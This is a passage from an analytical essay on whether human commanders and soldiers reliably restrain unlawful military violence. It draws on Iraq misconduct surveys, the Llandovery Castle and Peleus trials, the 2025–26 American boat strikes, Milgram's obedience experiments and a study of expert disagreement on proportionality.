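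But comrades can also restrain each other. Terry and McQuinn describe experiments in which Australian and Philippine soldiers considered a hypothetical operation that would kill many civilians. The researchers varied the share of the soldier's unit that held a given view of the operation between a quarter, half and three quarters. Peers' opinions moved soldiers towards restraint, and most of the effect had appeared by the time half the unit objected, so an army may not need to persuade everyone.

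Dehumanisation means learning to see the enemy as less than human, for example as vermin or a disease. Politicians, journalists and intellectuals often make these comparisons, and soldiers find them useful before they kill and when they explain the killing to themselves afterwards. The Army's trainers in Iraq taught that cursing civilians was a warning sign of worse behaviour. That is plausible, but the published figures do not show whether the soldiers who cursed civilians later hit them.

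Dehumanisation is one form of what the psychologist Albert Bandura called moral disengagement, in which people keep their moral standards but find ways not to apply them. A soldier who believes that killing civilians is wrong may feel that his own people are the real victims, or that the enemy broke the rules first. He may use euphemisms such as "mopping-up operations", avoid finding out who died, or blame the dead for having been there. He can also shift responsibility to his superiors or spread it across his unit. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard drew on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments for this last point.

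Fighters come to do wrong gradually, because stopping would mean admitting that what they have already done was wrong. Knowing the law does not always prevent this, since fighters who already have their excuses may use the law in bad faith to explain away what they did.

Unlike an account based on cruelty, this account explains why sane people with ordinary consciences commit most violations. Its weakness is that the evidence comes from questionnaires, which recorded how fighters justified violations and whether they said they would obey the rules, but not what they had done in battle. A justification that someone gives afterwards may have played no part in the decision.

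Distance from the victim may make it easier to ignore the consequences of an attack. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard argued that people find it hard to kill at close range without special conditioning, but never feel that reluctance when they kill on a screen. Terry and McQuinn add that detachment makes it easier for drone operators to dehumanise the enemy. Neither study compared soldiers who attack from far away with soldiers who fight face to face, so this is still a hypothesis, though a reasonable one.

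### Did most soldiers refuse to shoot?

The belief that soldiers are naturally reluctant to kill comes in large part from S. L. A. Marshall, an American journalist who served as an army historian in the Second World War. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), Marshall claimed that no more than a quarter of the men in an average infantry company, and often only about 15 per cent, fired at the enemy during a battle. He said he based this on interviews with about 400 companies soon after they had fought. He thought the men held back partly because they had grown up believing it was wrong to kill. Dave Grossman, a former army officer, later based *On Killing* (1995) partly on this claim. He argued that most people have an inborn resistance to killing at close range and that modern armies have learned to train it away.

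There seem to be no records behind Marshall's figure, which, if right, would mean that the typical soldier is much gentler than the surveys from Iraq suggest. The military historian Roger Spiller went through Marshall's surviving papers in the 1980s and found no tally of who had fired. John Westover, who accompanied Marshall to many of the interviews in Europe, could not remember him asking soldiers whether they had fired. Marshall also gave different totals at different times for the number of companies he had interviewed, and he would hardly have had time to interview 400 of them in the way he described.

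Evidence from other armies and wars also counts against Marshall's figure. The historian Robert Engen read questionnaires from about 160 Canadian infantry officers, completed during the same war. Few complained that their men did not fire, and some thought their men fired too much. Heller noted that about 90 per cent of soldiers in Vietnam shot at the enemy. Grossman attributes that to better training, but a simpler explanation is that Marshall's figure was wrong.

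Like Marshall, Lionel Wigram, a British officer who watched infantry platoons in Sicily in 1943, thought that a few men did most of the fighting. But Wigram was describing fear. A soldier may hold his fire for reasons other than mercy, such as being frightened, seeing no one to shoot at, or not wanting to give away his position.

### What makes soldiers hold back

There is better evidence that armies can teach restraint. After the 2007 survey showed no improvement, the general in charge of American forces in central Iraq ordered ethics training for the whole command. Officers and sergeants taught their own subordinates in small groups for 60 to 90 minutes, using a script and clips from war films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. The groups discussed looting, how to tell whether a child was a combatant, and when to report a comrade.

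Warner and colleagues compared two random samples from one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. The first answered the survey in August 2007, three to four months into a 15-month tour. The second answered it three to four months after the training, which took place between December and January.

| | Before training (397 soldiers) | After training (421 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed civilians to their faces | 29.7% | 20.7% |
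| Damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a civilian unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a comrade mistreat a civilian | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

These are large changes for about an hour of discussion, although the fall in hitting and kicking could be due to chance. Even after the training, more than a third of the soldiers did not say they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.

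Some of the improvement might have happened without the training. Warner and colleagues had no untrained brigade for comparison, and they couldn't track individual soldiers because the responses were anonymous. Soldiers who had recently heard their sergeant's views on ethics may also have had a better idea of which answers were expected.

There may also have been less combat. The questions about misconduct covered roughly three months in each survey, but the questions about combat covered the whole tour. In the first sample, 50 per cent had come under attack or ambush. The second sample had been in Iraq about seven months longer, but the figure was only 51 per cent. Unless the samples differed by chance, few soldiers can have come under attack for the first time in those extra months. Some fighting continued, since the share who had fired their weapons rose from 19 to 26 per cent. But less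 combat would have helped reduce misconduct, because combat was its best predictor.

Warner and colleagues reply that misconduct across Iraq generally rose the longer soldiers had been in the country. However, the U.S. Army found in its 2007 survey that misconduct fell again in the last four months of a tour, and Warner and colleagues did their second survey at about the start of those months. The training probably did some good, though how much is uncertain. It probably helped particularly with soldiers' willingness to report each other, because a quieter war does not obviously explain why that increased.

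Officers' training seems to matter too. Terry and McQuinn cite research by the political scientist Andrew Bell, who found that American units in Iraq and Afghanistan were less violent towards civilians when their officers had received more intensive training in restraint. This held even after Bell allowed for the officers' ability to lead in combat. The officers with more training may have been more careful people to begin with, so this is not proof either.

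Good intentions can also fail under strain. During a week-long exercise, Australia's Royal Military College kept cadets short of food and sleep while instructors tried to draw them into simulated unlawful acts. Many went along, and were shocked when they heard recordings of the exercise afterwards. They said the experience had taught them more than anything else about why they needed firm principles before going to war.

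The two Red Cross studies disagree about what armies should appeal to. In 2004, Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard advised teaching the law without appealing to morality. They argued that a rule draws a clear line, whereas fighters can always stretch a moral value to fit what they have done. They thought it was a mistake to treat combatants as morally autonomous, and trusted instead in training, strict orders and punishment. In *Behaviour in war*, Stephens (2015) disagreed with this emphasis on law over values.

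In 2018, new Red Cross research asked how to make armed groups less violent towards civilians (Kaplan and Bell 2018, *What Are the Roots of Restraint?*). Terry and McQuinn partly revised the Red Cross's earlier view, keeping its advice to build the law into orders and training but concluding that soldiers follow the law better when it is also part of how they see themselves. Such soldiers don't kill prisoners, both because the rules forbid it and because "it's not who we are". Soldiers in both armies said that army values influenced them more than the threat of punishment. Terry and McQuinn also point out that courts reject the excuse of just following orders, which would make little sense if soldiers had no moral autonomy.

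The 2018 position seems more sensible, especially for small units operating far from any superior. But it relies heavily on what soldiers say motivates them, and people prefer to credit their values rather than their fear of a court martial. Another advantage of the earlier position is that strict orders can restrain people who don't want to spare anyone.

Self-interest can also lead commanders to spare civilians. In Afghanistan, civilians harmed by NATO-led forces became more sympathetic to the Taliban, but harm by the Taliban did not win support for NATO. Even a NATO commander who did not care about Afghans therefore had a reason to avoid killing them. When three armed forces fought over Kodok in South Sudan in 2017, they looted the whole town except the hospital. The Red Cross had urged all sides to respect the hospital, but it later concluded that a major reason they spared it was that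 they wanted to keep the population from leaving. Such restraint lasts only as long as it is useful, and it does little to protect people whose departure a commander would welcome.

### The commander far from the fighting

Most of this evidence concerns people who search houses and see their friends die. The commander who approves the warehouse strike may work in another country and never meet anyone who lives near the target.

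Combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct in the brigade that Warner and colleagues studied. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week off base averaged 19 points on the combat scale, while those who mostly stayed on base averaged 8. A commander at a distant headquarters would presumably score even lower, and so has less reason to want revenge. But commanders also lose people under their command and may be angry about what the enemy has done to their country.

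But the surveys in Iraq measured cruelty at close quarters, such as kicking a man or smashing his furniture. A commander can approve a strike that kills forty people without hating anyone. The surveys did not cover the attitude that matters most here, which is how many civilian deaths a commander will accept for a given military gain. There seems to be no comparable survey of the officers who approve air strikes.

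Moral disengagement may also be easier at a headquarters than on a patrol. The commander sees the people living near the target as a number in an estimate. Analysts identify the building, a lawyer checks the file, and the crew drop the bomb where they are told to, so everyone involved can honestly believe that somebody else made the important judgement. Even Marshall thought men fired more readily when several of them served the same weapon.

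Drone crews are a partial exception, because they watch the people they kill. In 2013 the military researchers Jean Otto and Bryant Webber found that American drone pilots were diagnosed with mental-health problems at about the same rate as pilots of manned aircraft, after they adjusted for differences such as age and previous deployments. This suggests that people who work through a screen can still feel distress. But distress after a strike is not evidence that the pilot was more reluctant to carry it out.

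An experiment in the Australian army, reported by Terry and McQuinn, comes closest to testing how officers think about a planned strike. In the experiment, soldiers advised their commander on whether to attack an important bomb-maker in a residential area, where civilians would probably die. Some learned that the legal officer thought the attack was unlawful, some learned that most of their unit thought it was unethical, and some learned both. Officers responded more strongly than enlisted soldiers to each objection, and officers' support for the attack fell most when they heard both.

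The attack was hypothetical, and nobody was pressing the officers for an answer. Still, the result suggests that many officers would hold back if the people around them objected. It also suggests that their restraint may depend heavily on those people, so the same officers may be just as ready to agree when the lawyer has approved the strike and the staff want to go ahead.

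## Will the person who decides refuse an unlawful order?

A commander at headquarters usually has some freedom to turn down a proposed strike. The pilot or drone operator who carries it out has received an order, and so has the commander if a superior proposed the strike. People under orders are legally supposed to refuse an order that is manifestly unlawful and to obey in nearly every other case.

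### What "manifestly" leaves out

Armies could hardly function if each soldier decided which orders were valid, so military law presumes that orders are lawful. A court martial can punish American soldiers who disobey an order if it later decides that the order was lawful. Soldiers who obey an unlawful order generally have a defence, unless they knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known.

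These rules make obedience the safer choice for a soldier who is unsure whether an order is lawful. A soldier who refuses a lawful order may go to prison, but one who obeys an unlawful order is protected unless it was obviously unlawful. The duty to refuse therefore applies to orders to shoot prisoners or burn a village with the people in it, but not to a pilot's order to bomb the warehouse when he doesn't know the displaced family is inside.

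Countries differ on when a soldier may disobey an order. Grimal and Pollard's *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* contrasts the United States, where soldiers may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, with Germany, where an order must also respect human dignity and serve a military purpose. Under the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. The treaty has no such rule for war crimes, so the judges must decide how obvious the crime was.

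### The lifeboats of the *Llandovery Castle*

A German court gave the classic statement of the rule. On the evening of 27 June 1918 the submarine U-86 torpedoed the *Llandovery Castle*, a British hospital ship, in the Atlantic south-west of Ireland. The 258 people on board were all crew or medical staff. The submarine's commander, Helmut Patzig, suspected the ship was carrying American airmen. His orders forbade such an attack in those waters, and two of his officers, including Ludwig Dithmar, had advised against it.

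The ship sank in about ten minutes, but at least three lifeboats got clear. Patzig questioned survivors from one of them and found no evidence of airmen or ammunition. The crew then went below, leaving Patzig, Dithmar, another lieutenant named John Boldt and a gunner on deck, and the submarine opened fire on the lifeboats. The court concluded that the shells had destroyed two boats and killed the people in them. Only the 24 people in the third boat survived. Patzig kept the sinking out of the log, drew a false course on the chart and made the crew promise to keep quiet. The chief engineer, who heard the firing from below, said he had not wanted to know what was happening on deck.

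Nobody could find Patzig after the war, so in 1921 the German Supreme Court in Leipzig tried Dithmar and Boldt. Legion Magazine quotes Boldt's defence: "I obeyed my commander. His orders were law." The judges agreed that subordinates need not question their orders and can normally assume they are lawful. But they held that this does not apply when everybody, including the accused, knows that an order is without any doubt against the law. They thought such cases would be rare, but that killing defenceless people in lifeboats was one of them.

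The court gave each man four years in prison for assisting in the killing. It treated their habit of obedience as a mitigating circumstance, because refusing a commander on a submarine would have taken unusual resolve. But it also found that a refusal would have worked, because Patzig wanted to keep the sinking secret and could not have done so without his officers' cooperation. Neither man served much of his sentence. By the end of January 1922 both had escaped with the help of former submarine officers, according to the Press Association's *War Criminals*. Dithmar got over the prison wall to a waiting car after someone bribed his warder.

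In June 1921, a month before it tried Dithmar and Boldt, the Leipzig court acquitted Karl Neumann, who had torpedoed another hospital ship, the *Dover Castle*. The German Admiralty had told its commanders that the Allies were moving troops and ammunition in hospital ships, and had ordered attacks on them. The court excused Neumann because the Admiralty's explanation had led him to believe the order was lawful.

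A British military court followed the *Llandovery Castle* judgment in 1945. *Law Reports Vol 1*, a collection of war crimes trials, describes how Heinz Eck, commander of another German submarine, sank the Greek steamer *Peleus* in 1944 and then spent about five hours destroying the wreckage and rafts with machine guns and grenades. Eck said he wanted to leave no trace that might lead aircraft to his boat. The court's legal adviser said that no sailor can carry a library of international law with him, but that the illegality of this order "must have been obvious to the most rudimentary intelligence". The court sentenced Eck and two of his officers to death.

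The chief engineer, Hans Lenz, recognised that the order was wrong but still took part. He told Eck, his commander, that he disagreed with it, and Eck answered that he still thought it right. Later Lenz saw a sailor about to fire at a target in the water. He thought the man too bad a sailor to be trusted with such an order, so he took the gun and fired it himself, though no one had ordered him to shoot. He received a life sentence.

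### The American boat strikes

On 2 September 2025, American forces attacked a speedboat in the Caribbean that the government said was carrying drugs. The attack killed nine of the eleven people on board. The other two were clinging to the wreckage when the military struck again and killed them, according to *US strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (Toropin, 2026). The White House has confirmed the second strike.

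Accounts of the order conflict. Citing two anonymous sources, the Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given a spoken order to leave no survivors. The Pentagon called that completely false. Five officials told the New York Times that Hegseth had ordered a lethal strike beforehand, had not said what to do if anyone survived, and gave no further order after seeing footage of the survivors. Admiral Frank Bradley, who directed the operation, told members of Congress that there had been no order to kill everyone. The White House said that Hegseth had authorised the strikes and that Bradley had acted within his authority and the law.

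If Bradley's account is right, he was the final decision-maker for the follow-up strike and had no unlawful order to refuse. The duty to refuse would then have fallen on the people below him, and no public account describes any of them refusing. According to press accounts, roughly 40 minutes passed between the two strikes, so the decision was not made in a split second, and Bradley consulted a military lawyer before striking again. The lawyer's advice is not public.

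Others had objected to the campaign as a whole. NBC News reported that the senior military lawyer at Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for Latin America, had warned in August that the strikes might be unlawful. More senior officials overruled the lawyer, according to the report. Hegseth had removed several of the armed forces' top lawyers that February. Southern Command's commander, Admiral Alvin Holsey, was also worried about the legal authority for the strikes, according to anonymous officials. He announced in October that he would retire early but gave no reason.

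The administration relies on an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the president on the law. Its lawyers reportedly argued that the cartels use their cocaine profits to pay for violence, so the boats and their cargo are lawful targets. President Trump told Congress on 1 October 2025 that the United States was in a "non-international armed conflict" with the cartels, meaning a war between a state and an armed group.

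Many outside lawyers reject this, because such a conflict requires an organised armed group and sustained fighting, and smuggling doesn't count as fighting. Even John Yoo, who wrote some of the most permissive legal opinions of George W. Bush's presidency, said there had to be a line between crime and war. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, said the strikes were taking place outside any armed conflict. A UN Human Rights Council report of September 2026 found reasonable grounds to believe that 68 attacks, which had killed 223 people, were crimes against humanity.

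If there is no armed conflict, the ordinary rules for police apply. Officers may kill only to stop an imminent threat to life, so even the first strike on each boat is unlawful. If there is an armed conflict, smugglers might be lawful targets as members of an armed group, but shipwrecked people are protected unless they start fighting again. The follow-up strike is very hard to defend in either case. The Pentagon's law of war manual lists an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal one.

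The administration says the military was aiming at the boat, which it wanted to destroy completely. Eck said something similar about the rafts. Eck's defence failed on the facts, since a commander mainly worried about his submarine would have left at full speed. The court did not decide whether military necessity could ever justify such a killing. Bradley's defenders could say that wreckage with cocaine still in it was worth destroying, but people who watched the video or heard his briefing thought the two men were signalling for help or trying to surrender.

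The crews who carried out the rest of the campaign are in a position closer to Neumann's in the *Dover Castle* case. The government's highest legal advisers had told the armed forces that the strikes were lawful, and a drone operator cannot be expected to overrule them on whether an armed conflict exists. The strikes may well be illegal, as most specialists seem to think, without being manifestly so to the person who fires. A government that wants its orders obeyed can make almost any campaign look legally doubtful rather than obviously criminal if its lawyers will write the opinion.

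Little has happened to anyone involved. Bradley took over all of US Special Operations Command a month after the follow-up strike. The House of Representatives ended its inquiry in December 2025, while the Senate's continued. Congress made some Pentagon funding conditional on the Pentagon handing over the unedited video, and the Pentagon's inspector general opened an investigation in May 2026. Six Democratic members of Congress recorded a video telling troops that they could refuse illegal orders. Trump called them traitors, and the Pentagon began investigating one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired naval officer.

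The military reportedly changed its procedures after 2 September to provide for rescuing survivors, and in October the Navy picked up two people who had survived another strike and sent them home. But after a strike on 16 June 2026, the Coast Guard searched for two survivors and gave up a day later, having found no sign of them, Toropin reports. From late August, American forces took the crews off several boats before sinking the boats, which suggests that capture was possible in at least some cases. Lethal strikes continued, however, and by the end of November 2026 the campaign had killed at least 249 people.

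### What American troops say they would do

Before the boat strikes began, the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts asked 818 active-duty American troops about illegal orders. The survey ran from 13 to 30 June 2025, according to OpenVoiceNews' *U.S. Troops Navigate Duty Amid Illegal Orders* (2025). Four in five understood that they had a duty to disobey orders that violated the constitution, human rights or humanitarian law, according to UMass Amherst (2025). Another 9 per cent said they would obey any order, 9 per cent did not know and 2 per cent declined to comment.

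The researchers, Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso, also asked troops to describe in their own words when they would disobey a superior. About a quarter mentioned orders to harm civilians. This is encouraging, because answers people think of themselves are better evidence than answers they pick from a list.

But troops who can give an example of an illegal order may still fail to recognise one they receive, since it will usually come with a reason. They are told to strike a boat full of narcoterrorists, or a building that intelligence has linked to the enemy, and hardly ever to "harm civilians". Carpenter and Santoso themselves point out in Talking Points Memo's *Majority of US Troops Surveyed Say They’re Aware of Their Duty* that troops learn to obey and do not learn the finer points of the law, though they can be prosecuted for obeying a manifestly unlawful order.

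A survey also doesn't measure conduct. Respondents faced no commander or court martial, and most probably knew which answer made them look better. Carpenter calls whether troops would actually disobey "a murkier question," as quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. By November 2025, troops faced that question in practice. Senator Elissa Slotkin, one of the lawmakers in the video, said serving troops had told her they were worried about their own liability for operations like the boat strikes, according to Kiowa County Press' *Just follow orders or obey the law?*. The strikes continued even though those troops had evidently noticed the legal problem.

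### Milgram's experiments

The best-known test of what people do, rather than what they say they would do, took place at Yale in 1961 and 1962. The psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers they were helping with a study of learning. An experimenter instructed each volunteer to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising in stages to 450. The other man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the first version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to 450 volts, although the actor had pounded on the wall and then fallen silent.

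When Milgram described the experiment to psychiatrists, they predicted that only about one person in a thousand would finish. The share who finished changed greatly as he varied the conditions.

| Version of the experiment | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Victim in another room | 65% |
| Victim in the same room | 40% |
| Volunteer must press the victim's hand onto a metal plate | 30% |
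| Experimenter gives the orders by telephone | 21% |
| Two other "teachers", both actors, refuse to go on | 10% |
| Someone else presses the switch and the volunteer only assists | 93% |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to continue | 0% |

Most of these groups had about 40 people, so small differences between them could be due to chance, but the range from none to nearly all is far too wide for that. The version in which the volunteer only assisted is closest to the position of the staff behind a modern air strike.

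Later researchers have questioned what Milgram measured. The psychologist Gina Perry went through his archive and found that the experimenter often departed from the script and pressed people much harder than Milgram had reported. Many volunteers also said afterwards that they had doubted the shocks were real, and those who fully believed in them were more likely to stop. Some of the doubters may have been making excuses, since it is more comfortable to say you saw through a trick than to say you thought you were torturing a man. Still, obedience among people who believed they were causing pain was probably below 65 per cent.

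Milgram thought that people under authority stop feeling responsible and come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think instead that the volunteers carried on because they believed in the experiment and wanted to help science. They point to the prompts the experimenter used when someone hesitated. He began with requests, then said that the experiment required the volunteer to continue, and finally gave a plain order: "You have no other choice, you must go on." The order hardly ever worked, and when Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2006, every volunteer who heard it refused.

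Burger's volunteers were only somewhat more likely to refuse than Milgram's. For ethical reasons, Burger stopped the experiment at 150 volts, when the victim first demands to be let out, and 70 per cent were ready to go further, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's version.

Haslam and Reicher's account fits the evidence better than blind obedience does, but it is hardly more reassuring about war. A soldier willing to die for his country surely believes in its cause more strongly than Milgram's volunteers believed in the study of memory. Such belief would also explain why Lenz fired without an order. However, soldiers learn in advance that some orders are criminal, whereas Milgram's volunteers had no training and only an hour in a strange laboratory.

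### The famous refusals

People who trust a human to make the final decision often mention someone who said no, such as the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson. On 16 March 1968, he flew over the Vietnamese village of My Lai while American infantry were murdering its inhabitants. The Army later counted 347 dead, and the Vietnamese government 504. Thompson landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, told his two crewmen to fire on the Americans if they started shooting, and got other pilots to fly the villagers out. He then reported to his superiors, which helped stop the killings.

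Nobody had ordered Thompson to shoot anyone, so he intervened in a crime rather than refusing to commit one. He also had advantages that the soldiers on the ground lacked. He could see the whole village, belonged to a different unit, and had two men beside him who agreed with him. Several infantrymen did refuse to fire, at greater risk, and are much less famous. Their refusal didn't stop the massacre, because enough others fired.

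A court martial convicted only one man of the killings, Lieutenant William Calley. He said he had been following orders, and he served about three and a half years, mostly under house arrest. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said Thompson was the one who deserved punishment. The Army gave Thompson a medal for the rescue thirty years later, in 1998.

Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, is often credited with preventing a nuclear war. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small practice charges to force the submarine B-59 to the surface. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, the air was stifling, and the boat carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire it but needed two other officers to agree, and only Arkhipov refused.

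Much of this rests on one witness, Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, who spoke about it some forty years later. Orlov recalled Savitsky shouting that they would sink the Americans and ordering the crew to prepare the torpedo. But he did not describe a vote. He said that Savitsky got his anger under control after talking to Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. The commander of another submarine in the group doubted that Savitsky had given such an order. In Arkhipov's account, from 1997, the dangerous moment came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft fired close by and a captain might have thought he was under attack. Arkhipov probably did help to calm Savitsky. But he was the brigade's chief of staff and at least Savitsky's equal, so he could advise him as a colleague without defying a superior.

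Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre on the night of 26 September 1983 when satellites signalled a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warnings.

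Petrov's job was to judge whether the warning was real, and he judged it correctly under intense pressure. He had no missiles under his control and no order to launch any. People dispute what would have happened if he had judged wrongly. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a launch needed confirmation from several systems. That statement suited the Russian government, but others probably would have had to make the same mistake. A false report could still have been very dangerous, because Soviet leaders feared an American first strike and had only minutes to respond.

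These cases show that one person's judgement can matter a great deal, and that people can think clearly under severe strain. They don't show how often people refuse unlawful orders, partly because neither Soviet officer received one. The sample is also badly skewed, because historians write about refusals with dramatic results and rarely about individual soldiers who obeyed. The bias is even stronger for nuclear weapons, because if an officer had made the wrong choice, few historians might have survived to record it.

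Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of middle-aged Germans sent to occupied Poland, is one of the rare cases in which somebody could count both the men who took part in a killing and those who did not. In July 1942 its commander told about 500 men that they were to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. The historian Christopher Browning estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of those assigned to the killing avoided it or dropped out, and the rest kept shooting.

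Quiet resistance to unlawful orders also rarely gets into the archives. A commander who expects a refusal may never give the order, and a pilot can report a technical fault instead of arguing. A British observer at the Leipzig trial believed that Dithmar had quietly told the survivors to get away before the shooting began. The true rate of refusal is therefore unknown and could be higher than the known cases imply.

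### What makes refusal likelier

Having allies seems to matter most in whether someone refuses an order. Obedience in Milgram's experiment fell from 65 to 10 per cent when two other people refused, and it disappeared when the authorities contradicted each other. The Australian officers reacted in much the same way when they turned against a strike after their lawyer and their unit objected, whereas Lenz objected alone and gave in.

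Refusal also depends on what the person knows. Thompson could see the bodies, and Petrov knew that the satellites were unreliable. The crew sent to bomb the warehouse know too little to see any reason to refuse.

Time gives people a chance to ask questions and find allies, but they may not use it, as the 40 minutes before the follow-up strike show.

Soldiers may also overestimate what would happen to them if they refused. Historians who searched for Germans executed for refusing to shoot unarmed civilians have not found a proven case, and the policemen Browning studied mostly risked being called weak. In a modern army, a soldier who refuses would probably face a stalled career, a transfer or the contempt of friends. That is still a lot to risk over an order that only might be illegal, particularly when a court could later rule that it was lawful.

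Refusal is also more effective when the person refusing is hard to replace. Patzig needed both of his officers to keep the secret, so either of them could probably have saved the lifeboats by refusing. A drone operator who refuses to fire can be replaced within minutes, and the next operator will know that the first was relieved for refusing.

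## Do experts agree on what the law permits in a given attack?

Dithmar and Boldt could see that shelling lifeboats was a crime. A commander who approves air strikes usually faces a harder question, because the target is military but people live beside it. Those who argue for a human final decision assume that the commander can tell what the law permits in these cases. If so, careful commanders given the same information should usually reach the same answer, and so should their lawyers.

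### Weighing deaths against advantage

Written as a formula, the proportionality rule makes an attack unlawful when H > k × M, where H is the expected number of civilian deaths, M is the military advantage, and k is the number of deaths that one unit of advantage can justify. But the law doesn't specify a unit for M or a value for k. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, who studies public policy at the Hebrew University, says of this coefficient in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*.

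A commander might try to measure both the military advantage and the civilian harm in lives. Suppose the warehouse holds 200 rockets, and about one in fifty of the rockets fired so far has killed someone. At that rate, destroying them would save about four people, while the bomb would probably kill six neighbours. One commander might call that excessive because six is more than four. Another might answer that "excessive" does not mean "greater", and that losing the rockets would also delay the enemy's next ground attack. But if the enemy has plenty of other rockets and few launchers, the strike may save nobody. The treaty does not specify how far a commander should take any of this reasoning.

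Lawyers also disagree about what to count. Gillard (2018), in a paper for the British research institute Chatham House, treats identifying the harm the attacker could foresee, giving it a weight, and deciding whether it is excessive as separate steps. According to Bohrer and Osiel (2013), in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*, the law gives no clear answer on how to weigh the safety of the attacker's own troops against that of civilians. For example, a pilot who flies lower may aim better but is easier to shoot down.

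### The reasonable commander

Lawyers usually fill this gap by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided. A committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign recommended this standard in 2000. The committee admitted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably value civilian lives and military advantage differently, and that commanders from different armies might disagree. But it expected reasonable commanders to agree in many cases that the harm to civilians was clearly disproportionate.

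The test in the Galić judgment settles what information a commander should have used, but it gives much less guidance on how many deaths would be justified given that information.

Many lawyers think this flexibility is necessary. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, describes proportionality as a matter of judgement and legal reasoning, and worries that targeting software will reduce it to arithmetic. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* also objects to treating proportionality as a question an algorithm could answer. Wright (2012) wants more structure, and proposes a seven-step targeting method with a partly subjective, partly objective standard for "excessive". A paper from the JCFA, an Israeli research institute, argues instead that outsiders should respect the field commander's professional discretion, within some limits.

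Judgement need not be arbitrary. Doctors also make decisions without a formula, and a court can ask other doctors what a competent one would have done. But that works only to the extent that doctors agree. Likewise, the "reasonable commander" standard is useful only to the extent that actual commanders agree, and researchers can measure how much they do.

### How many deaths would experts allow?

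*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) reports the most direct test of whether experts agree. The researchers questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. The officers had served 17 years on average, and most had combat experience. About 70 per cent of the academics considered themselves qualified to sit on an official inquiry. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), a Hebrew report by three of the researchers, gives the fullest account of the results.

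Each participant read about two attacks in the same invented war. Country B has invaded country A without justification, to annex a large part of it. After two weeks, both sides have lost many soldiers and civilians, and A has slowed but not stopped the invasion. In one scenario, A has damaged B's air defences and can now bomb B's general headquarters, which would seriously weaken B's ability to run the war. In the other, A can bomb a fairly small air base, and B has two others. Both targets are next to densely populated areas. In both cases, A cannot gain the same advantage in a less harmful way, and the opportunity will probably be gone by the next day.

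Participants first said whether the target was legitimate, leaving civilian deaths aside. Those who said yes could then allow the attack only if it endangered no civilians, allow it almost regardless of how many civilians would die, name the largest number of civilian deaths they would permit, or say they could not give a reasoned answer.

| | Academics | Officers | American public |
|---|---|---|---|
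| **Headquarters** | | | |
| Called it a legitimate target | 91.1% | 97.4% | 73.9% |
| People who named a number | 66 | 99 | 196 |
| Median number of deaths permitted | 125 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Range of the middle half of answers | 50–500 | 30–200 | 10–100 |
| **Air base** | | | |
| Called it a legitimate target | 89.3% | 94.9% | 69.9% |
| People who named a number | 69 | 99 | 160 |
| Median number of deaths permitted | 50 | 50 | 40 |
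| Range of the middle half of answers | 15–100 | 20–100 | 12–100 |

The researchers looked for three signs of reliable judgement, because no survey can show whether a number is correct. They called these convergence (experts give similar answers), sensitivity (people permit more deaths for a more valuable target) and robustness (irrelevant details don't change the answers).

The academics and officers passed the test of sensitivity because, on average, they permitted significantly more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. The public did not. The academics and officers also chose the two extreme answers less often than the public, so they evidently understood that the rule calls for weighing. But the officers' median was 50 for both targets, so the difference in their averages must have come largely from officers who gave high numbers for the headquarters.

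To check that their results were robust, the researchers varied the order of the targets, whether the attack was in the past or the future, and whether the text mentioned 30 civilian deaths. None of these changes clearly affected the officers. Statman and colleagues conclude that the academics showed bias, but the evidence is weak because, in their detailed analysis, only the order of the targets had an effect on the academics that came near statistical significance.

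Both groups of experts failed the test of convergence. The averages were far above the medians because a few people gave enormous numbers. The officers' average for the headquarters was 11,448, which seems mostly due to one officer who answered about a million. But even the middle half of the answers covered a wide range. As a rough standard, the researchers proposed that this range should be no larger than the median. For the headquarters, non-American academics came closest, with a range 1.15 times their median, and American officers were furthest away, at 5.43 times. The cut-off is arbitrary and the non-American academics missed it only narrowly, but the American officers would fail any reasonable cut-off.

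### Two officers and one headquarters

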